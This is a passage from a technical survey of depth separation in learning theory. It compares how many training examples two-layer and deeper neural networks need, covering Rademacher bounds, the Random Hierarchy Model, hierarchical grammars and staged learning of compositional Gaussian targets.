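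Bob's rule returns a network that costs at most as much as this one. To show that it also does well on new inputs, Parkinson and colleagues use Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely the best member of a family can match random labels of +1 and −1 on n inputs. If a family can match random labels well, a good fit to the sample says little about new data. For three-layer networks with a cost of at most M, the Rademacher complexity is at most of order M^(3/2)/√n, whatever their width. Test error and training error then differ by at most about

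M³·√(log(1/δ)/n).

Since M is of order d^(5/2), M³ is of order d^(15/2). Making the difference smaller than ε/2 therefore requires on the order of d¹⁵·log(1/δ)/ε² examples, which is the number in the theorem. With that many examples, any three-layer network that fits the sample without learning the target has a larger weight penalty than Bob's rule allows.

Neither part of the theorem requires infinite width. Alice's lower bound holds whenever her networks are allowed more than three units per training example, which is enough to build the spikes. Bob's networks need a width of order d^(7/2)/√ε.

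### Can the extra layer hurt?

A penalty on three-layer networks could in principle favour the wrong functions for some targets that Alice learns easily. Parkinson and colleagues proved that Bob still never needs exponentially more data than Alice if the inputs are again random pairs of unit vectors and the labels contain no noise.

Suppose Alice succeeds with m examples. Her network costs no more than memorising those examples, so some accurate two-layer network has a cost of at most about m^((d+3)/(d−1)). An additional layer that passes its inputs on unchanged turns it into a three-layer network, and this raises the cost only slightly:

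R₃(f) ≤ (4/3)·R₂(f) + 4d/3.

The target therefore has a cheap three-layer approximation, and the Rademacher bound shows that Bob can learn it from on the order of

(d + m^((d+3)/(d−1)))⁶·log(1/δ)/ε²

examples, where m is the number that Alice needs for an error of ε/64. If m is polynomial in d, so is Bob's number. Together with the first theorem, this means that the targets Alice can learn from polynomially many examples are a strict subset of those Bob can.

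This guarantee is weak in practice because of the sixth power. If Alice needs 1,000 examples, the formula allows Bob to need more than 10¹⁸. So the theorem does not show that three-layer networks can learn easy targets from as few examples as two-layer networks.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem's lower bound on Alice's error is very small, at 0.0001. Always answering 0 gives a squared error of about 0.23, so the bound would still allow her to remove more than 99.9% of that error with a modest sample. Parkinson and colleagues say that a higher bound is possible. Their argument about sign changes supports about 0.006 for large d, which they round down to simplify the proof. Even that would allow her to remove 97% of the error.

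The bounds on the number of examples are loose too. For d = 100 and an error of 0.00027, Bob's bound is about 10³⁷ examples times an unspecified constant. Alice's lower bound reaches only about 4 × 10³⁴, so the two bounds do not prove that Bob needs less data at this dimension. The proof guarantees a gap only in higher dimensions, where the exponential overtakes the power of d. Parkinson and colleagues conjecture that three layers need far fewer examples than the bound they could prove.

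They also acknowledge that the target becomes steeper as d grows. Its slope with respect to the inner product is 6d^(3/2), or about 540 for d = 20. Practical predictors may not be this steep. Safran, Reichman and Valiant's target from the section on oscillating functions has a bounded slope, but their theorem concerns width and weight size rather than the number of training examples.

Neither rule is a training algorithm, which is the most serious limitation for practice. Bob's rule assumes that he can find a network with a nearly minimal weight penalty, and nobody has shown that gradient descent finds one for this target. Alice's lower bound applies only if training reaches a best trade-off, which it may not do if it stops early or settles in a poor local minimum. Parkinson and colleagues call the effect of training dynamics a major open question.

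The lower bound also doesn't cover every method that outputs a two-layer network. Training Bob's network and then rewriting it as a wide two-layer one needs no more data than Bob does. Alice could also add the d products x₁x′₁, …, x_d x′_d to her inputs. The target then varies along a single direction, so a two-layer network can express it with a polynomial penalty, and the argument used for Bob applies to her too. The exponential data requirement comes from combining two layers, a penalty on squared weights, and the raw inputs.

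### Does later work extend the gap?

The later paper *A Class of Random-Kernel Network Models* (Tian, 2025) announces a "depth separation theorem in sample complexity" in its abstract, but the samples it counts are random features drawn for the outermost layer of a kernel model, not training examples. The deeper model's claimed advantage grows with the square of an adjustable steepness parameter, not exponentially with d. The lower bound for the shallow model is also doubtful, because the proof treats a sufficient number of features as a necessary one.

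Parkinson and colleagues suggest that others could use their proof to turn gaps in width into gaps in data. A sampling argument connects the two. Given a two-layer network with weight penalty R, one can draw its units at random, with probabilities proportional to their contributions to the penalty, and average them. Slightly more than 3R²/ε² units are enough to keep the root-mean-square error relative to the original network within ε. So if narrow two-layer networks with moderate weights cannot approximate a target, two-layer networks with a small penalty cannot either, whatever their width.

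The theorem of Bortolotto and colleagues on Gaussian inputs looks like a good candidate for deriving a bound on data. It shows that the number of units, multiplied by the largest size of any unit's output, must be at least of order 2^(d/4), which is close to a lower bound on representation cost. A bound on data would also require a way to memorise Gaussian samples with low representation cost, and a version of Bob's guarantee for inputs of unlimited length. Bortolotto and colleagues prove neither, since their paper is about width.

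Extending the gap to deeper networks looks harder. Safran proved exponential gaps in width between all adjacent depths, but the proof uses inputs exponentially far from the origin. The Rademacher bound grows in proportion to the distance of the farthest input from the origin, so the number of examples it guarantees to be enough for the deeper learner would also be exponential.

The gap may depend on penalising squared weights in particular. Nakhleh and Nowak (2026), in *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, study the path norm, which multiplies the absolute weights along each route from input to output and adds up the products. The two penalties differ greatly for steep functions, because slopes multiply from layer to layer while squared weights only add up. The 20-fold tent map, for example, needs a sum of squared weights of only about 800 in a deep network but more than four trillion in a two-layer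 one. This advantage disappears under the path norm. Nakhleh and Nowak proved that, for functions of one variable, any number of extra layers lowers the norm by at most a constant factor.

The exponential gap between Alice and Bob remains when the penalty is the path norm. Another of Nakhleh and Nowak's results implies that the path norm of a three-layer network is at most R₃^(3/2), which is polynomial in d for Bob's approximation. For two layers, the path norm is essentially the same as R₂, so Alice's is still exponential in d. Bob's advantage comes from computing the inner product before applying the sawtooth, whereas the tent map's came from extreme steepness along a line.

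Vaintrob and Hänni (2026), in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, connect width and data for a different learning rule. Their Bayesian learner starts with random Gaussian weights and makes each setting exponentially less likely the worse it fits the sample. The targets are functions of d bits, and the network is scaled so that its hidden features can adapt to the data. They proved that, at any fixed depth, an infinitely wide learner of this kind reaches vanishing error from polynomially many examples if and only if some network of that depth, with width and weights polynomial in d, approximates the target with vanishing error. Even the two-layer learner can therefore learn the parity of any subset of the bits from polynomially many examples, whereas kernel methods need exponentially many.

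Vaintrob and Hänni's theorem can be applied to two and three layers in turn, though they do not compare depths themselves. If small three-layer networks compute a target that small two-layer networks cannot approximate, the three-layer learner needs polynomially many examples and the two-layer learner needs more than any polynomial. A likely example is the parity of the number of positions at which two bit strings both have a one, provided that the known lower bound for two layers also holds for the bounded activation functions in their theorem. This gap in data would require neither a sawtooth nor a penalty on squared weights, though "more than any polynomial" is a weaker claim than "exponentially many". It would also share a limitation with Bob's result, since Vaintrob and Hänni do not claim that practical training algorithms behave like their Bayesian learner.

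## The Random Hierarchy Model: an exponential gap measured, and half of it proved

Parkinson and colleagues proved their gap for learning rules that gradient descent may not carry out. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, instead trained ordinary networks by gradient descent on artificial data, measured how many examples each network needed, and looked for a law that explained the measurements. Their data come from the Random Hierarchy Model, a family of classification tasks that imitates how a picture breaks down into a face, the face into eyes and a mouth, and those into edges.

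### From a label to an input

The Random Hierarchy Model generates each input from a class label. The label expands into s symbols, each of these expands into s symbols from the next vocabulary, and after L levels the result is an input of d = s^L symbols. There are n_c classes, and each vocabulary has v symbols. Every class and every symbol has m interchangeable expansions, which Cagnetta and colleagues call synonyms. An input is generated by picking one of the m at random at every step. The experimenter also draws the lists of expansions at random, once per task, so that no two symbols share an expansion. The learner sees only the inputs and their labels, not the rules or the intermediate symbols.

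Here is a complete task with two classes (+ and −), L = 2, s = 2, m = 2 and v = 3:

| Symbol | One expansion | The other |
|---|---|---|
| + | ab | ca |
| − | bb | ac |
| a | xy | zx |
| b | yy | xz |
| c | zz | yx |

If + becomes ab, a becomes zx and b becomes yy, the input is zxyy. The other choices for a and b give xyxz, which has the same label but differs from zxyy in all four positions. Changing only the last symbol of zxyy gives zxyx, which comes from ac and belongs to the other class. A learner that relies on similar inputs having similar labels will do badly here.

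Each input in this task takes three choices between two expansions, so each class has 8 inputs and the task has 16. In general an input takes (d − 1)/(s − 1) choices, so the number of possible inputs is

n_c·m^((d−1)/(s−1)),

which grows exponentially with d. If n_c = v and m = v^(s−1), every string of d symbols is a possible input. Most of the experiments below use this full case. The label is then a composition of small functions, as in the section on functions composed of small parts, but the parts are random lookup tables instead of smooth functions.

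### What the experiments measured

The deep networks were convolutional, with L + 1 layers and with wiring that matches the tree: the first layer reads the input in groups of s symbols, the next reads the results in groups of s, and so on. Cagnetta and colleagues counted a task as learned once the test error fell below a tenth of the error of random guessing. The error stayed high up to a certain sample size and then dropped steeply. That size was about

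n_c·m^L

for all the tasks they tried, whatever the size of the vocabulary. Since d = s^L, this is a power of d. For s = 2 and m = n_c = 8 it equals 8d³.

Two-layer networks instead needed a fixed share of all possible inputs. With s = 2 and m = n_c = 8, the two laws give:

| Levels L | Input length d | Deep networks, n_c·m^L | All possible inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 512 | 4,096 |
| 3 | 8 | 4,096 | about 16.8 million |
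| 4 | 16 | 32,768 | about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ |

Matching the wiring to the tree helps, but it isn't essential. When s = 2, deep networks with fully connected layers needed about 2^L times as many examples as the convolutional ones. That factor equals d, so the total is still polynomial in d. A shortage of units didn't limit any of the networks, because Cagnetta and colleagues made them wide enough to fit the training data completely and to reach the point where extra units no longer improved test accuracy.

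The evidence for the two-layer law is much weaker than the table suggests. The two-layer runs that Cagnetta and colleagues show all have L = s = 2, so every input has four symbols, and only the vocabulary varies. In those tasks m = n_c = v, so the number of possible inputs is v⁴ and the deep law is v³. The measured gap is therefore a factor of about v, which grows linearly with the vocabulary size, not exponentially. The last two rows of the table rest on the assumption that a two-layer network still needs a fixed share of all inputs when the hierarchy gets deeper. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) makes the same inference explicitly, arguing that the requirement grows exponentially with d because the networks need a finite fraction of the data and the total amount of data grows exponentially with d.

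The inference is plausible and could be tested with little computing. With L = 3 and four symbols per vocabulary, there are only 65,536 possible inputs, and by the deep law a deep network would need 256 examples. That law is meant for large m, so it may be inaccurate at this size. Cagnetta and colleagues also used different error thresholds for the two kinds of network: 70% of chance for the two-layer networks and 10% for the deep ones. The looser threshold favours the shallow networks, so it does not inflate the gap.

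Depth alone was not enough either. Cagnetta and colleagues used lazy training on the matched convolutional networks, which makes them behave like kernel methods. With small training sets, these networks did as well as ordinary deep networks, but their error never fell to zero, even when the training set contained nearly every possible input.

### Grouping the synonyms

Deep networks can succeed because synonyms have the same statistical relation to the label. In the small task above, all inputs that begin with zz or yx belong to class +, all those that begin with yy or xz belong to class −, and those that begin with xy or zx are split evenly. A learner that only counts the labels for each opening pair can therefore sort the six pairs into three groups, which are exactly the expansions of c, b and a, without seeing those letters. It can do the same for the last two symbols, then replace every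 pair with the name of its group, which shortens the input from four symbols to two. In a deeper hierarchy, it would repeat the procedure until only the label remained.

In larger tasks the frequencies differ much less, and a small sample blurs them. Take s = 2, L = 3 and m = n_c = v = 8. If a pair of symbols carried no information, each class would have a probability of 12.5% given that pair. With random rules the true probability deviates from this by a relative amount of about

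√(mv/m^L),

which is 0.35 here, or roughly 4 percentage points. Estimating the probability from n examples adds a relative error of about √(n_c·m·v/n), because only one example in n_c·m·v has a given pair in a given position together with a given class. With 400 examples this error is 1.13, three times the signal. The two are equal when n = n_c·m^L, or 4,096, which is the number of examples at which the deep networks learned the task. One more level in the hierarchy divides the signal by √m, and since sampling error shrinks only with the square root of n, compensating for this takes m times as many examples.

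Cagnetta and colleagues also analysed a single step of gradient descent in a simplified two-layer network that sees one group of s symbols. The step changes the hidden weights for each possible group by an amount that depends only on how often the group occurs with each class. With enough data, synonyms have the same frequencies, so the network learns to represent them identically. The analysis covers the first grouping but not the training of a whole deep network.

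To check whether real training does the same, they defined a measure called synonymic sensitivity. They replace an input's groups at some level of the hierarchy with random synonyms, then divide the average squared change in a layer's activations by the average squared difference between that layer's activations on two unrelated inputs. The result is 0 if the swap leaves the layer's activations unchanged, and near 1 if it changes them as much as replacing the entire input would.

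In convolutional networks trained on tasks of various sizes, the second layer's sensitivity to the lowest-level synonyms fell from about 1 towards 0 at around n_c·m^L examples. In a task with L = 3 and v = 8, where every layer was measured, insensitivity to synonyms at the lowest level appeared from the second layer on, insensitivity at the next level from the third, and so on up the hierarchy. The insensitivity appeared at the same sample size in every layer, and the test error fell along with it.

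Some rules leave no correlation between the parts of an input and its label. If + in the small task expanded into aa or bb, and − into ab or ba, each possible first pair would occur equally often with both labels, and counting would reveal nothing. Cagnetta and colleagues built larger tasks of this kind, which generalise the parity problem. Deep convolutional networks with the right wiring stayed close to chance on them, particularly for vocabularies of more than two symbols, even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs. Random rules matter because they nearly always leave some correlation.

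A two-layer network can also detect these correlations, but in the full task with m = 8 and L = 3, the four pairs of an input, each taken separately, explain less than a tenth of the variation in the label. The rest depends on how the pairs combine. A deep network can learn this from the shortened input, but a two-layer network has no further hidden layer in which to do so.

The correlations can be used with fewer examples than end-to-end training needs. Cagnetta and colleagues tried an algorithm that works one layer at a time, alternating a single gradient step with explicit clustering of the resulting representations. In the full case it should need about √n_c·m^L examples, which roughly matched the experimental results. For m = n_c = 8 and L = 3, this is about 1,450 examples, compared with 4,096 for end-to-end training.

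### A proof for the deep side

Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, proved that a deep network can learn these tasks from about as many examples as the experiments suggest. Their network has L convolutional layers, and gradient descent trains them one at a time, starting with the layer nearest the input. The number of examples is

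O(m^((1+o(1))L)),

where o(1) stands for a quantity that goes to zero as the input gets longer. The number of units and of training steps is polynomial too.

Each layer applies fixed random sines and cosines, which approximate a Gaussian kernel, to a group of s symbols. A linear map is then trained to predict the label from the first group alone. Since only this map is trained, the problem is penalized least-squares regression, which gradient descent is certain to solve. After rescaling, the output is close to the class probabilities given that group. Synonyms have the same class probabilities, so their outputs nearly coincide, and the next layer receives approximately one point per set of synonyms. The layer applies the same weights to every other group in the input.

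Each layer is thus close to the kind of Gaussian kernel machine that Bengio and colleagues showed fails on parity. Each layer succeeds because the layers below it have already mapped inputs that belong together to nearly the same point.

Ren and colleagues describe three general conditions under which they expect such layer-by-layer training to work:

- **Correlation.** The label correlates with the low-level parts of the input, so that a lower layer can learn something before the layers above it have learned anything.
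- **A clean signal.** A lower layer trained to predict the label does not overfit by absorbing structure that belongs to higher levels. Later layers could not undo this.
- **Identifiable features.** A lower layer that fits the label well also ends up with features that later layers can use. They need not be the original symbols.

They present these conditions as sufficient but not necessary, and as a guide rather than a theorem. For the Random Hierarchy Model, they replace the conditions with precise assumptions. The important one is that the probability lists of any two groups at level l that are not synonyms differ by at least K·m^(−l/2), where l counts levels from the label down and K is not too small. Telling the lists apart then takes on the order of m^l examples, up to smaller factors. The lowest layer needs the most examples, and the total for all layers is of the same order as the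 number for that layer.

The proof also assumes that the network's designer knows the tree, including s and where each group begins and ends, but not the expansions. It also requires that each expansion belong to a single symbol and that no group be too rare. Ren and colleagues checked the assumption about probability lists for random rules, subject to a uniformity condition, when m, s and the vocabulary all grow like log d.

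The guarantee is weak at the sizes used in the experiments, because the o(1) absorbs a factor that includes v²m²sL and the square of a logarithm. With every unspecified constant set to 1, a failure probability of 1%, s = 2 and m = v = 8, the bound for L = 3 is about a billion examples, although there are only 16.8 million possible inputs. For L = 4, it is about 10 billion examples, compared with 2.8 × 10¹⁴ possible inputs. So the theorem confirms the growth rate of the deep law, but not the figure of 4,096. It also doesn't cover training all layers at once, as Cagnetta and colleagues did.

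### What a proof for the shallow side would have to state

The lower bound for shallow networks appears to remain unproved as of December 2026. *Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods* (2026) describes the gap as suggested by empirical evidence. Ren and colleagues call the shallow bound "heuristic and empirically verified", which is too strong for measurements at a single input length. They also quote the bound as m^(s^L), which cannot be right for every s. With s = 3 and L = 3, it would require m²⁷ examples, but the task has only n_c·m¹³ inputs.

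A theorem would first have to name a shallow learning rule, because with unlimited computing time one could search for a set of rules that fits the data, then flatten it into a two-layer network, as in the opening section, without any further data. For s = 2, L = 4 and m = n_c = v = 8, each level assigns one of 8 parents to each of 64 pairs, so there are at most 8²⁵⁶ sets of rules. By the finite-class bound in the opening section, about 6,100 examples are enough to get the error below a tenth of chance with 99% probability.

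The theorem would also need a condition on the vocabulary, because the two-layer law fails when there are many more symbols than the rules use. Take n_c = 2, m = 2, s = 2 and L = 5, with 1,000 symbols in each vocabulary. There are about 4.3 billion possible inputs of 32 symbols each, but at most 32 different symbols can appear in the first position for each class. With random rules, the two classes will rarely share one of these symbols. Looking up the first symbol in a table therefore gives the right class about 97% of the time, and a few hundred examples are enough to fill the table. This lookup is a linear function of the input in the usual encoding, so it doesn't need a hidden layer. The lookup fails in the full case, because every symbol can then begin an input.

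A suitable statement might be that, in the full case with v fixed and L growing, gradient descent on a two-layer network of any width needs at least 2^(cd) examples to bring the error below a fixed fraction of chance for most random sets of rules. Here c is a positive constant that does not depend on d. The statement is limited to most sets because a few have no correlations at all, and deep networks fail on those too.

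The closest result so far is the theorem of Ren and colleagues on constant and logarithmic depth, from the section on oscillating functions. Its targets are different functions, which add up products of two inputs, products of four, and so on up to the product of all d. At least a third of their squared size lies in products of √d or more inputs. The theorem's constant-depth networks, which have smooth activations, are always close to a polynomial of degree well below √d, so they fail to capture that third and have a root-mean-square error of at least 1/4.

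A similar argument might work for the Random Hierarchy Model, where the label also depends mainly on combinations of many symbols. But it would show that such networks cannot express the target, however much data they are given. Cagnetta and colleagues instead claim that their two-layer networks do learn once they have seen a large enough share of the possible inputs. The argument also would not cover ReLU networks.

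### An earlier separation with another meaning of "shallow"

*Deep Learning and Hierarchical Generative Models* (Mossel, 2016) proves both halves for a related model, but its shallow learner is not a network. The model comes from evolutionary biology. An ancestor has a string of letters, like a stretch of DNA. Each of its b children copies each letter with probability λ and otherwise replaces it with a random one, and the process repeats for many generations. The data are the strings of the last generation. Labels such as "dog" belong to whole branches of the family tree. The learner sees every string but only some of the labels, and must predict the rest.

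Every input in the Random Hierarchy Model contains its own tree, whereas a single tree connects all the data points in Mossel's model.

Mossel calls an algorithm shallow if it uses the labelled strings only through summary counts, such as how often each letter occurs in each position among the dogs. Each count may involve several positions at once, up to a fixed number. The algorithm may use the unlabelled strings in full. Mossel proves that if bλ² < 1, then for suitable placements of the labels no shallow algorithm does noticeably better than guessing, however much computing time it has. If bλ > 1 and the alphabet is large enough, an efficient algorithm can reconstruct the family tree from strings of modest length, then label all the members of any branch that has labelled examples in the right places. For instance, if b = 4 and λ = 0.4, then bλ² is 0.64 and bλ is 1.6, so both results apply.

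The separation is proved, and it also holds for variants of the model where the alphabet changes along each branch or neighbouring letters interact. But a two-layer network trained in the usual way processes each labelled string as a whole and can respond to any combination of letters, so it is not shallow in this sense. The successful algorithm is also not a neural network. Ren and colleagues note that Mossel left open how the result relates to training deep networks by gradient descent.

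Mossel also proves that algorithms fail if they must label each string using only the labelled data. Part of the advantage therefore comes from unlabelled data. In the full case of the Random Hierarchy Model, unlabelled data doesn't help because all strings are equally likely.

### Grammars closer to language

In the Random Hierarchy Model every tree has the same shape, so a network can know in advance which symbols belong together. The trees of real sentences vary in shape. *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) studies a model in which each symbol expands into either two or three others. A sentence with L levels then has between 2^L and 3^L symbols, and the learner has to find out where each group begins and ends. The same string can also be produced in several ways. In the paper's example, which begins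 "the complex houses", a reader first takes "houses" for a noun and then discovers that it is the verb.

Their learning algorithm again relies on correlations with the label, but it first has to remove misleading ones. A pair of neighbouring symbols may be a complete group, part of a group of three, or the end of one group and the start of the next. When the vocabulary is large, complete pairs correlate most strongly with the label, so the algorithm identifies these first, then subtracts their effect to find the groups of three.

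Parley and colleagues prove that the algorithm recovers the rules when it knows the correlations exactly, and they calculate how many examples it takes to estimate them well enough. If expansions into two and three are equally likely, and a symbol has m₂ of the former and m₃ of the latter, the number is about

8^(L−1)·v·m₃·m₂^(L−1).

With v = 8, m₂ = 2, m₃ = 16 and L = 3, the requirement is 32,768. Each additional level multiplies it by 16 and makes the typical sentence 2.5 times as long, so the requirement grows roughly as the cube of sentence length.

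They conjecture that deep networks need the same number of examples up to a constant factor. In experiments with two and three levels, convolutional networks and transformers (the architecture behind current language models) both followed the predicted growth as the vocabulary increased, but with different constant factors. With three levels, a network with the two possible group sizes built in needed far fewer examples than a transformer, and an ordinary convolutional network fell in between. When sentences were truly ambiguous, the networks' loss levelled off at the lowest value any classifier could reach.

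These experiments include no two-layer networks. Parley and colleagues expect that a network needs at least L layers to learn from polynomially many examples, and they cite Cagnetta and colleagues for the claim that methods that do not rebuild the tree cannot do so. For the fixed tree, the evidence for that claim comes from the runs with four-symbol inputs and from the lazy networks.

Other training methods can exploit the same structure. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (2026) cites work in which a model called CLAPP learned the hierarchy from about as many examples as ordinary training needs, but without backpropagation, the usual way of computing gradients through many layers. In *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, Favero (2025) found that diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step, also learn such grammars from a number of examples polynomial in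 d. The theory also predicts an abrupt change at a certain point in the generating process. Favero observed this change in models of real images and text, which is some evidence that natural data have a similar layered structure.

Cagnetta and colleagues tried to apply their law to real images, the ten classes of CIFAR-10, by assuming three levels and between 5 and 15 synonyms per feature. The law then gives a requirement of between about 1,000 and 30,000 training examples, which is comparable to what modern networks need on that data set. But nobody has counted the synonyms in photographs, and the range is so wide that the match is weak evidence for the law.

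## Targets learned in stages by gradient descent: gaps that are mostly polynomial

For the Random Hierarchy Model, researchers have proved only the part of the gap that concerns deep networks. Other theorists have replaced the model's symbols with numerical inputs, usually d independent Gaussian variables, because they can then calculate how many examples gradient descent needs at each stage of training. For targets on these inputs, the number of examples a deeper network needs typically grows as a lower power of d, such as d^1.5 instead of d². Some results include exponential gaps, but in width, weight size or training time rather than in the number of examples.

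### What a kernel method learns from d^κ examples

With Gaussian inputs, a target splits into uncorrelated parts of degree 1, 2, 3 and so on. In one variable, these parts are multiples of the Hermite polynomials, which begin z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z. For example, z³ is the sum of a degree-3 part, z³ − 3z, and a degree-1 part, 3z.

Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari proved in *Generalization error of random features and kernel methods* (2021) that a kernel method given d^κ examples can learn only the parts of the target whose degree is at most κ. *The Computational Advantage of Depth* (Dandi, Pesce and colleagues, 2025) starts from this limit.

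This is because a standard kernel treats all directions in the input space alike, so it has to estimate every possible term of a given degree. With d = 1,000 inputs, there are about 500,000 quadratic terms and 167 million cubic ones. The limit ignores constant factors, so it gives d², or a million examples, for the quadratic part and d³, or a billion, for the cubic part.

For a target of fixed degree, this data requirement is still polynomial in d. It grows faster than any polynomial in d only if the degree also grows with d, as it does for the parity of all d bits.

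### Why a few directions do not require depth

Two-layer networks avoid the limit when the target depends on only a few weighted sums of the inputs. Such a target, called a multi-index model, has the form g(u₁·x, …, u_r·x), where the u's are directions and r stays fixed as d grows.

When the target depends on only one direction u, it has the form g(u·x), and a simplified first step of gradient descent shows how training finds u. The step moves a hidden unit's weights roughly along the average of x·g(u·x), the input multiplied by its label. By Stein's lemma, a standard identity for Gaussian variables, this average equals u multiplied by the average slope of g. An estimate from n examples has a random error of length about √(d/n), so a moderate multiple of d examples is enough to find u, provided the average slope isn't zero. Training then only has to fit g, a function of one variable. If g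 is a cubic polynomial and d = 1,000, finding the direction takes thousands of examples, while a kernel method needs about a billion to learn the target.

When a function's average slope is zero, as with z⁴ − 6z² + 3, plain gradient descent can need many more examples. Dandi and colleagues note that small changes to the algorithm, such as using the same data more than once, bring that number close to the known lower limit for algorithms of this kind, so a third layer could reduce it only slightly further. *Provable Guarantees for Nonlinear Feature Learning in Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2023) proves that a three-layer network learns a one-direction target from about d examples, which only matches the existing results for two layers. Multi-index targets therefore show that training the hidden features helps, but they cannot show that depth is needed.

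### A target with an intermediate stage

Dandi and colleagues designed a target with too many directions for this shortcut. The d inputs first feed m = d^ε hidden features, where ε lies between 0 and 1. Each feature zᵢ is a weighted sum of the inputs, and the m directions are perpendicular to one another. The features then combine into a single number,

h = (a₁P(z₁) + … + a_mP(z_m))/√m,

where P is a polynomial of degree k, and the label is g(h). In their main example, ε = 1/2, P(z) = (z² − 1) + (z³ − 3z), and g is the S-shaped function tanh. With 1,000 inputs, the target passes through about 32 hidden features, then one number, then the label.

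A three-layer network can learn the target in the same order:

| Layer | What training has to find | Examples | With ε = 1/2, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | d^ε directions, each with d coordinates | d^(1+ε) | d^1.5 |
| Second | a polynomial of degree k in d^ε variables | d^(kε) | d^1.5 |
| Output | the one-variable function g | less than any fixed power of d | negligible |

Ignoring constants, the example target takes d^1.5 training samples to learn, or about 32,000 for d = 1,000. A kernel method needs about 1,000,000 to learn the quadratic part alone.

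The network isn't given the hidden features, but it can learn their directions because the label correlates with h, which contains the terms zᵢ² − 1. If all the a's are equal, the quadratic part of the label is proportional to z₁² + … + z_m² − m, which measures how much of the input lies in the space spanned by the hidden directions. The gradient pulls each hidden unit's weights towards that space. After training, each unit computes a random mixture of the hidden features and almost nothing else.

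Dandi and colleagues proved these sample requirements, up to an arbitrarily small increase in the exponents, for a three-layer network trained one layer at a time on fresh data. The second layer takes a single large step, which the algorithm rescales to undo the correlations between the first layer's outputs. Without this rescaling, the second stage would need d^(2kε) samples, which is d³ in the example and more than the kernel needs for the quadratic part.

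The theorem doesn't strictly cover the example, because it assumes that the a's are all equal and that g has no parts of degree 2 to k. The example draws the a's at random and uses tanh for g, which has a part of degree 3. Dandi and colleagues regard both conditions as technical and expect the result to hold without them.

Learning in stages also requires the label to correlate with the intermediate features, as in Ren and colleagues' proof for the Random Hierarchy Model. The sign of h₁h₂h₃, where h₁, h₂ and h₃ are separate intermediate features, doesn't meet this condition because it doesn't correlate with any one of them.

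### Where a two-layer network would stop

The two-layer thresholds come from a heuristic argument. A two-layer network should also find the hidden directions from d^1.5 examples. Its hidden units are then random functions of the √d features, and training the output weights amounts to using a kernel method on those features. The kernel limit applies again with √d in place of d, so learning the parts of the target that have degree j in the z's takes (√d)^j examples.

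With d^1.5 examples, the two-layer network can therefore learn the parts of degree 2 and 3. Since tanh is odd, the next part of the label behaves like h³, which starts at degree 6 because h starts at degree 2. Learning it would take (√d)⁶ = d³ examples, or a billion for d = 1,000. Between 32,000 and a billion examples, the two-layer network would hardly improve, while the three-layer network would already have learned the whole target.

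By this argument, the number of examples the two-layer network needs to reach any fixed error grows as a fixed power of d. But no single power is enough to bring the error to zero, because tanh has components of every odd degree. The argument is weakest in assuming that the hidden units remain random mixtures of the features, since it does not rule out that further training might shape them to suit the target. *Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods* credits Dandi and colleagues with showing that deep networks need far fewer examples than any shallow model, which is more than their theorem establishes.

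Their simulations fit the predicted order. On a slightly steeper version of the example, a kernel method began to beat chance at about d²/2 examples, the number of quadratic terms, and never learned more than the quadratic part. Two- and three-layer networks both started to learn near d^1.5 examples. The two-layer network went on to outperform the kernel method, and the three-layer network's error fell below the predicted limit for two layers. Training all three layers together with ordinary backpropagation worked about as well as training them separately. But the inputs were fairly low-dimensional, so the simulations are better evidence for the order of events than for the exact exponents.

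For deeper targets of the same type, they expect one such stage per layer, with fewer relevant variables after each stage. Their proof covers a single stage, in which a layer recovers one feature after the layers below have recovered theirs perfectly.

### Polynomials of polynomials

This work builds on earlier results about targets of the form g(p(x)), where p is a polynomial of degree k in the d inputs and g is a one-variable polynomial of degree q. The whole target has degree kq, so a kernel method needs about d^(kq) examples. Wang, Nichani and Lee (2023), in *Learning Hierarchical Polynomials with Three-Layer Neural Networks*, proved that a three-layer network trained in two stages needs only about d^k examples, as many as it takes to learn p alone.

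They assume that p is a sum of about d independent terms, so its values are nearly Gaussian. If g(z) = z³, which is the sum of z³ − 3z and 3z, then the degree-k part of the target is approximately 3p. The first stage of training fits this part from d^k examples, even though the labels are values of p³, not p. The second stage fits the label as a function of the first stage's output alone.

Each stage is a kernel method on its own, but the limit on kernel methods doesn't apply to the two combined, because the second stage uses a feature that the first learned from the labels.

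Wang and colleagues tested this with p and g both cubic, so the target had degree 9. They trained all the weights at once, and for d between 16 and 40 the network needed roughly d³ examples. At d = 40, d³ is 64,000, while the kernel limit of d⁹ is about 2.6 × 10¹⁴.

Nichani and colleagues had earlier studied quadratic features, p(x) = xᵀAx, where A is a table of coefficients for all products of two inputs. *Learning Hierarchical Polynomials of Multiple Nonlinear Features with Three-Layer Networks* (Fu, Nichani and colleagues, 2024) allowed several such features at once. Both papers draw the inputs uniformly from a sphere, so the inputs are close to Gaussian when d is large.

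| Result | Target | Three layers | Kernel methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nichani and colleagues | degree-q polynomial of one quadratic feature | d⁴, or d² with a suitable activation function | d^(2q) |
| Wang and colleagues | degree-q polynomial of one degree-k feature | d^k | d^(kq) |
| Fu and colleagues | degree-q polynomial of several quadratic features | d⁴ | d^(2q) |

The guarantee of Fu and colleagues improves on kernels only when q is at least 3. One of their example targets, a sum of squared quadratic features, has q = 2, so the network and kernels both need about d⁴ training examples. Once the network has learned the features, it can learn a different polynomial of them with a number of extra training examples that doesn't depend on d.

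The gaps in the table are between three-layer networks and kernels. Wang and colleagues point out that existing guarantees for two-layer networks cover only targets that depend on few directions, while a typical p depends on all d directions. But the lack of a guarantee doesn't establish a lower bound on the number of examples two-layer networks need. Nichani and colleagues conjecture such a bound but don't prove it.

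### More features, and all layers at once

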